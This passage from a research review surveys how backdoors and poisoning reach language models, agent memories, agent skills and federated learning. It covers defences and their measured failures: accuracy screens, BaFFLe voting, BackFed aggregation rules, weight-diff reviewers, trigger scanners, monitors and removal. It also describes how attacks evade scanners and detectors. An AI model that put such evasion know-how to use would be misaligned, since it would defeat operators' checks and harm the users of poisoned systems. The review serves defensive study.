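Zhang and colleagues' own attack needs no secret trigger. Like the refund agent's rule about receipts, the behaviour is correct where the agent learned it and harmful elsewhere. Overall accuracy fell by 9.5 to 79 percentage points across all six combinations of system and benchmark. The largest drop, from 92% to 13%, was on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

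A screen with a representative held-out set would reject a skill that did this much damage. SkillClaw might admit it, because its validation tasks come from the day's sessions and may all resemble the tasks on which the agent learned the behaviour.

### Public marketplaces

Many users also install skills that strangers wrote and published. Testing all of these for accuracy would be difficult. Liu and colleagues profiled more than a million open-source skills, partly to see which they could verify, and wrote test tasks only for those. Harmless skills can also lower accuracy. A curated library of 10,000 open-source skills reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 79.8% to 78.1%, and on the hardest tasks from 72.1% to 62.1%.

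Scanners can check a skill's files without test tasks, but their results are inconsistent. In ClawHub Security Signals, a dataset of 67,453 skills from a public marketplace, the results of three scanners seldom matched. Another study of deployed marketplaces covered 238,180 skills, but both numbers are totals of skills rather than backdoors. A scanner's warning isn't evidence of a backdoor, since it may be about ordinary malware, such as a skill that steals passwords every time it runs. The backdoors described above all come from researchers' own experiments.

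Scanners may also do worse on skills that agents have written from experience. In the SkillX experiments, a language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. Harmless-looking names and descriptions were part of the reason. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 10% when it saw the whole skill and 36.7% when it saw only the content.

If a harmful skill gets through, the system's operator needs to know which runs it affected. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and 51 papers, then compares eight systems in detail. Those eight mostly had ways to supply skills, select them for a task and control what they could do. Of the 15 functions rated only partly present or unconfirmed, 14 concerned recording what happened in a run and using those records to revise skills. The comparison relied on documentation,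 so some of these functions may exist but be undocumented. Where they are missing, an operator who discovers a bad skill may be unable to tell which users it harmed.

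## Checks that look beyond average accuracy

An accuracy screen reduces a thousand answers to one number, discarding details that can expose a backdoor. For example, the accuracy of one street-sign detector in *BadNets* looked acceptable on average but not on speed-limit signs.

### Errors class by class

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, built a defence for federated learning on this idea. After each round, the server sends the new global model to ten random participants, who test it on their own labelled data and vote on whether to keep it. They compare its errors with the previous model's, one class at a time:

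$$v^{s}(y)=\text{err}_D(f)^{y\to *}-\text{err}_D(f')^{y\to *}, \qquad v^{t}(y)=\text{err}_D(f)^{*\to y}-\text{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}$$

Here $f$ is the previous model, $f'$ is the new one, and $D$ is the participant's data. The error marked $y\to *$ is the share of examples in $D$ that belong to class $y$ but get another label. The error marked $*\to y$ is the share that wrongly get the label $y$. With ten classes, each round produces 20 numbers.

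Suppose the old model mislabels 90 of 1,000 photographs and the new one mislabels 91. Average accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which almost any tolerance would allow. But the new model mislabels 15 cars, up from six, and makes eight fewer mistakes on everything else. For cars, $v^s$ is $0.006-0.015=-0.009$, nine times the change in average accuracy.

Whether that is suspicious depends on how much honest rounds vary. Each participant computes the same 20 numbers for recent accepted rounds and measures how isolated the newest set is. This measure, the local outlier factor, compares the set's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. The participant votes to reject the round if the factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted rounds. By default, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model if at least five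 participants vote to reject.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, one of whom used model replacement to make the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. None of the voters had such a photograph, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on ordinary pictures. When the server voted too and everyone looked back 20 rounds, the voters caught every poisoned update and rejected 2.9% to 4.3% of honest rounds. The server alone also caught every poisoned update but rejected 11.4% to 19.3% of honest rounds, so the participants' votes mainly reduced false alarms.

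Including participants in the check helped more when the attacker knew about it. The server alone then missed a third of the attacks in two of three settings, while the server and participants together missed none. The attacker can't predict how a model will behave on photographs that only other people have. But the experiments were small. Each setting of the main test had at most 15 poisoned updates, so even if the check caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

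A second test, on handwriting, should have been easier because the attacker relabelled a whole class and used no trigger. The method missed no attacks when it looked back 20 rounds, but it missed all of them when it looked back ten. An operator has to choose how far back to look without knowing what the attack will be.

A false alarm discards the whole round, including the honest updates. Each voter also has to download about 200 MB of past models, or perhaps 20 MB with compression. But the check works with secure aggregation, because nobody needs to see individual updates. Andreina and colleagues estimate that it could tolerate three malicious voters out of ten even if half the honest voters misjudged the model, but only with a quorum below five.

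The method can't detect a backdoor that leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, because the 20 numbers would be the same with or without it. It is also unclear how well the method handles attacks spread over many rounds, since the experiments used only model replacement, which probably has larger side effects.

Checking each benchmark score separately can help with language models too. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 language models. The models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models, but scores on one, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers raised the TruthfulQA score, so a screen that looks only for drops would have counted the change as an improvement. This comparison requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a model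 from a stranger seldom has.

### The size and direction of updates

Many federated defences need no test data, because they judge updates by size, direction or distance from one another. Researchers have usually tested these defences under conditions of their own choosing, which makes the published results hard to compare. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one framework and ran many of them under the same conditions. In the CIFAR-10 system, attackers controlled ten of the 100 participants, and the server picked ten participants at random each round. The server could read every update but had no clean data of its own.

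The table gives attack success over the last 30 rounds of each attack. The accuracy figures come from separate runs without an attacker, apparently on the same photographs.

| Server's rule | Sustained attack, fixed pattern | Sustained attack, rare inputs | One-round attack, fixed pattern | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
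| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 54.0% | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100.0% | 10.2% |

Robust Learning Rate, which reverses parts of an update when too few participants agree on their direction, has the lowest average attack success, but it leaves the model nearly useless, with 27.9% accuracy. Despite the low average, the backdoor reached 100% success in at least one round of each sustained attack. Among the rules that keep accuracy above 60%, none works against all three attacks. Krum resists the sustained attack with a fixed pattern but fails against the one-round attack, while clipping does the opposite.

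Other defences try to identify malicious updates and remove them before averaging. Two of these, FLAME and DeepSight, caught only 11.5% and 10.4% of the malicious updates in the sustained attack with a fixed pattern. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% of the time with no defence. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious, so it mostly removed honest ones. A third, BackdoorIndicator, caught 99.2% of malicious updates in the attack with rare inputs, but its false-alarm rate in rounds without an attacker was 99.1%.

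Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector. It caught about 83% of malicious updates, and about 83% of the updates it flagged were malicious. However, they set it up with the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real operator knows. Its false-alarm rate of zero in rounds without an attacker is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because it was set to remove nothing in those rounds. They also write that it cut the rare-input attack's success rate to below 20%, but their table lists 35.4%. On handwriting, it caught only 2.1% of the malicious updates in that attack.

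Dao and colleagues found that some attacks did worse than their designers had claimed. One attack splits a trigger among several participants, which was reported to work better than giving each of them the whole trigger. In their tests, the split trigger succeeded 37.8% of the time and the whole trigger 58.2%. The earlier study had assumed that all the attackers take part in the same rounds, which random selection makes unlikely. Another attack's code contained an error, and its success rate dropped significantly once Dao and colleagues fixed it.

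The strongest attack in the benchmark reached 100% success against every detector, but it works partly as an adversarial example rather than a backdoor. Its trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any malicious updates, and inspecting updates could not stop that part of the attack.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, also concludes that uneven data, which makes Krum unfair, undermines these aggregation rules.

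### Reading the change in a model's weights

Anyone with both a fine-tuned language model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a script that does this and lists on one page the tokens that the change affects most. A second language model reads the page along with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and flags anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

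The fine-tuned models had 270 million parameters and wrote code, and the main backdoor made that code send web requests to a different host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The brief protects honest suppliers who change something on purpose. When the brief listed the new host as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

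The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters and none of 12 that altered a single character of an address. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

A simpler check did better. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. The same reviewer used this list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the attacker's word had probably become a little more likely even without it. An accuracy test would miss that evidence because it records only whether the final answer is right.

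### Inspecting entries and training examples

A memory entry is easier to inspect than an update, because a person or a language model can read it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts the available checks by whether they run before the agent stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision.

Checks before storage have performed poorly on their own. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an existing admission filter, A-MAC, at its default settings, and attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on average. Combining two of the study's own policies reduced the success rate to under 12% for every language model except Llama, where it averaged 20%. Llama also tended to block legitimate entries, so the quality of the checking model also affects honest contributors.

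One alternative is to use detectors for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that they work much better on entries with explicit commands than on subtler ones. For example, a false memory that a user likes a certain drink contains no command. The paper also found that retraining the detectors on poisoned memories barely helped.

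A filter can also block every attack by rejecting every entry. In one run described in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter counted only two candidate entries as poisoned but rejected all 23, so none reached the agent's memory.

Other checks look for entries with unusual embeddings. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes one that takes about a millisecond per entry, compared with 1.2 seconds for a check by a language model. In the same paper's tests, Mem0, a memory system that rewrites entries before storing them, reduced AgentPoison's retrieval success to zero. Rewriting took about three seconds per entry. It probably works because AgentPoison depends on exact wording, so rewriting should be less effective against a false memory in plain language, since a paraphrase would keep its meaning.

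Poisoned text may look less unusual than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes training examples to which a small language model assigns low probability. With false alarms kept below 5%, it caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples, because these were more predictable than the clean ones on all three tasks. A defender who knew this could remove the most predictable examples instead, but the next attack might use text that is less predictable than clean text.

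Skills are harder to judge than single entries because scanners seldom agree on them, and harm in a record can become less obvious once an agent has turned the record into a skill. Reviewers are more likely to notice the harm if they keep the original records with the skill.

### Searching for the trigger

The checks so far rely on a backdoor leaving some trace, but a tester can also look for the trigger itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes two general methods that researchers settled on in a multi-year US research programme: looking for anomalies in the weights and reconstructing the trigger.

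Language models memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, which makes a secret trigger phrase easier to find than by random guessing. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that uses this memorisation. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often contain fragments of the poisoned training text. It then looks for recurring strings and scores them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner adds the ten best-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

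The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that put security flaws into code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

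The scanner requires the weights, so a customer who can only send queries can't use it. It also works best on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the full Microsoft method, but it suggests that sampling is much less likely to reveal a topic trigger than a fixed phrase.

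*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the output that an attacker wants the model to produce. If a backdoored model has learned to produce one particular sentence, giving it the first word is often enough to make it complete the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as a first word after ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that keeps recurring. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights.

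Across 153 models, the method had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a random backdoored model had a 98% chance of looking more suspicious than a random clean one. Older methods averaged 0.61. The new method did less well on Microsoft's models, where detection ranged from 43% to 92% in three model families and the program didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Its main results also depend on the assumption that the backdoor always produces the same text, which excludes most of the harmful agent actions described earlier.

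Hughes and colleagues tested whether defenders can find a trigger when they know what behaviour they fear but have no clean model to compare with. Three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, which might have worked without any backdoor. Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, so the result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that defenders can find an unknown phrase.

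Ranking also fails if almost anything sets off the behaviour. In one model, 97% of random candidates set it off, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares this with at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original model. In tests on two small models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew the method could reduce its success to zero while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. Khilar makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters, and says the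 TrojAI programme found that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large models.

None of these scanners covers an agent's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft's scanner examines the model's weights but not the agent's memory store.

### Limiting harm without knowing the trigger

An operator who can't find the trigger can still test rare cases. If a backdoor works on half the inputs in some category, five independent examples from that category will include at least one failure 97% of the time. A set of 1,000 tests could cover 200 categories this way. The operator would have to report each category separately and compare its results with the previous model's, because a model with 90% accuracy makes at least one ordinary mistake in five examples 41% of the time. These tests help only if they include the affected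 category. Some experimental evidence also supports using rare examples in training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, honest participants with correctly labelled images of planes weakened the backdoor.

A cryptographic signature proves which component wrote a memory entry, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that it doesn't prove the entry is true. The paper tested one defence based on signatures and one based on anomalies, and both failed when the attacker controlled a component with permission to write. It proposes checking entries against what the agent did. Even a plain record of origin would help after an attack, because the operator could use it to find everything else from the same source, including skills that agents have derived from it.

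Limits on influence are better supported by evidence, at least in federated learning. In the *BackFed* tests, clipping lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points and stopped the one-round attack, as Sun and colleagues' earlier results would suggest. Slowing the global model's updates is less clearly useful. When Dao and colleagues lowered the server's learning rate, the backdoor took longer to plant but also longer to fade, and they recommend a moderate rate.

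Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do. An agent that needs a person's approval to send money can't pay a stranger on its own, whatever is in its memory. This follows from how permissions work, but the studies above don't measure how much harm such restrictions would prevent in practice or how much useful work they would delay. Restrictions also don't prevent wrong answers that require no special permission, such as a biased recommendation.

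### Monitoring and removal

A backdoor that testing missed can still be detected when it is triggered, if the person checking has access to the model's internals. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used a simple weighted sum of a model's internal values in 2024 to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 99%. They fitted it without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Researchers had backdoored these models on purpose, so the result may not apply to other kinds of backdoor.

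Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when triggers are rare. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a monitor for models that write by filling in hidden words, and reports false-alarm rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, the lower rate means about 520 false alarms for each prompt with a trigger. An operator could run a second, slower check on the flagged prompts, but blocking them all would reject too many harmless ones.

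Detecting a trigger inside a model also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Similarly, Khilar found that the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method had read was restored to its original value.

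Cutting out parts of the model is cruder, and whether it weakens the attack depends on the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. Attack success fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that makes answers hostile, removing 90% of a model's parts raised attack success from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

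More training doesn't reliably help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that Anthropic tried several safety training methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the behaviour. A later method trains a model while disturbing its internal values. It removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, but only in the models its developers tested.

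In federated learning, the operator can restore an older model if they discover the attack soon enough. Without intervention, the backdoor can take a long time to fade. After Dao and colleagues stopped the sustained attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 system, the fixed-pattern backdoor still worked more than half the time for another 263 rounds.

The difficulty with a memory store is finding the harmful entry, as the *MemSecBench* tests showed. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful action back to the stored entries that caused it. This requires a log of what the agent retrieved, so the operator has to start keeping one before anything goes wrong.
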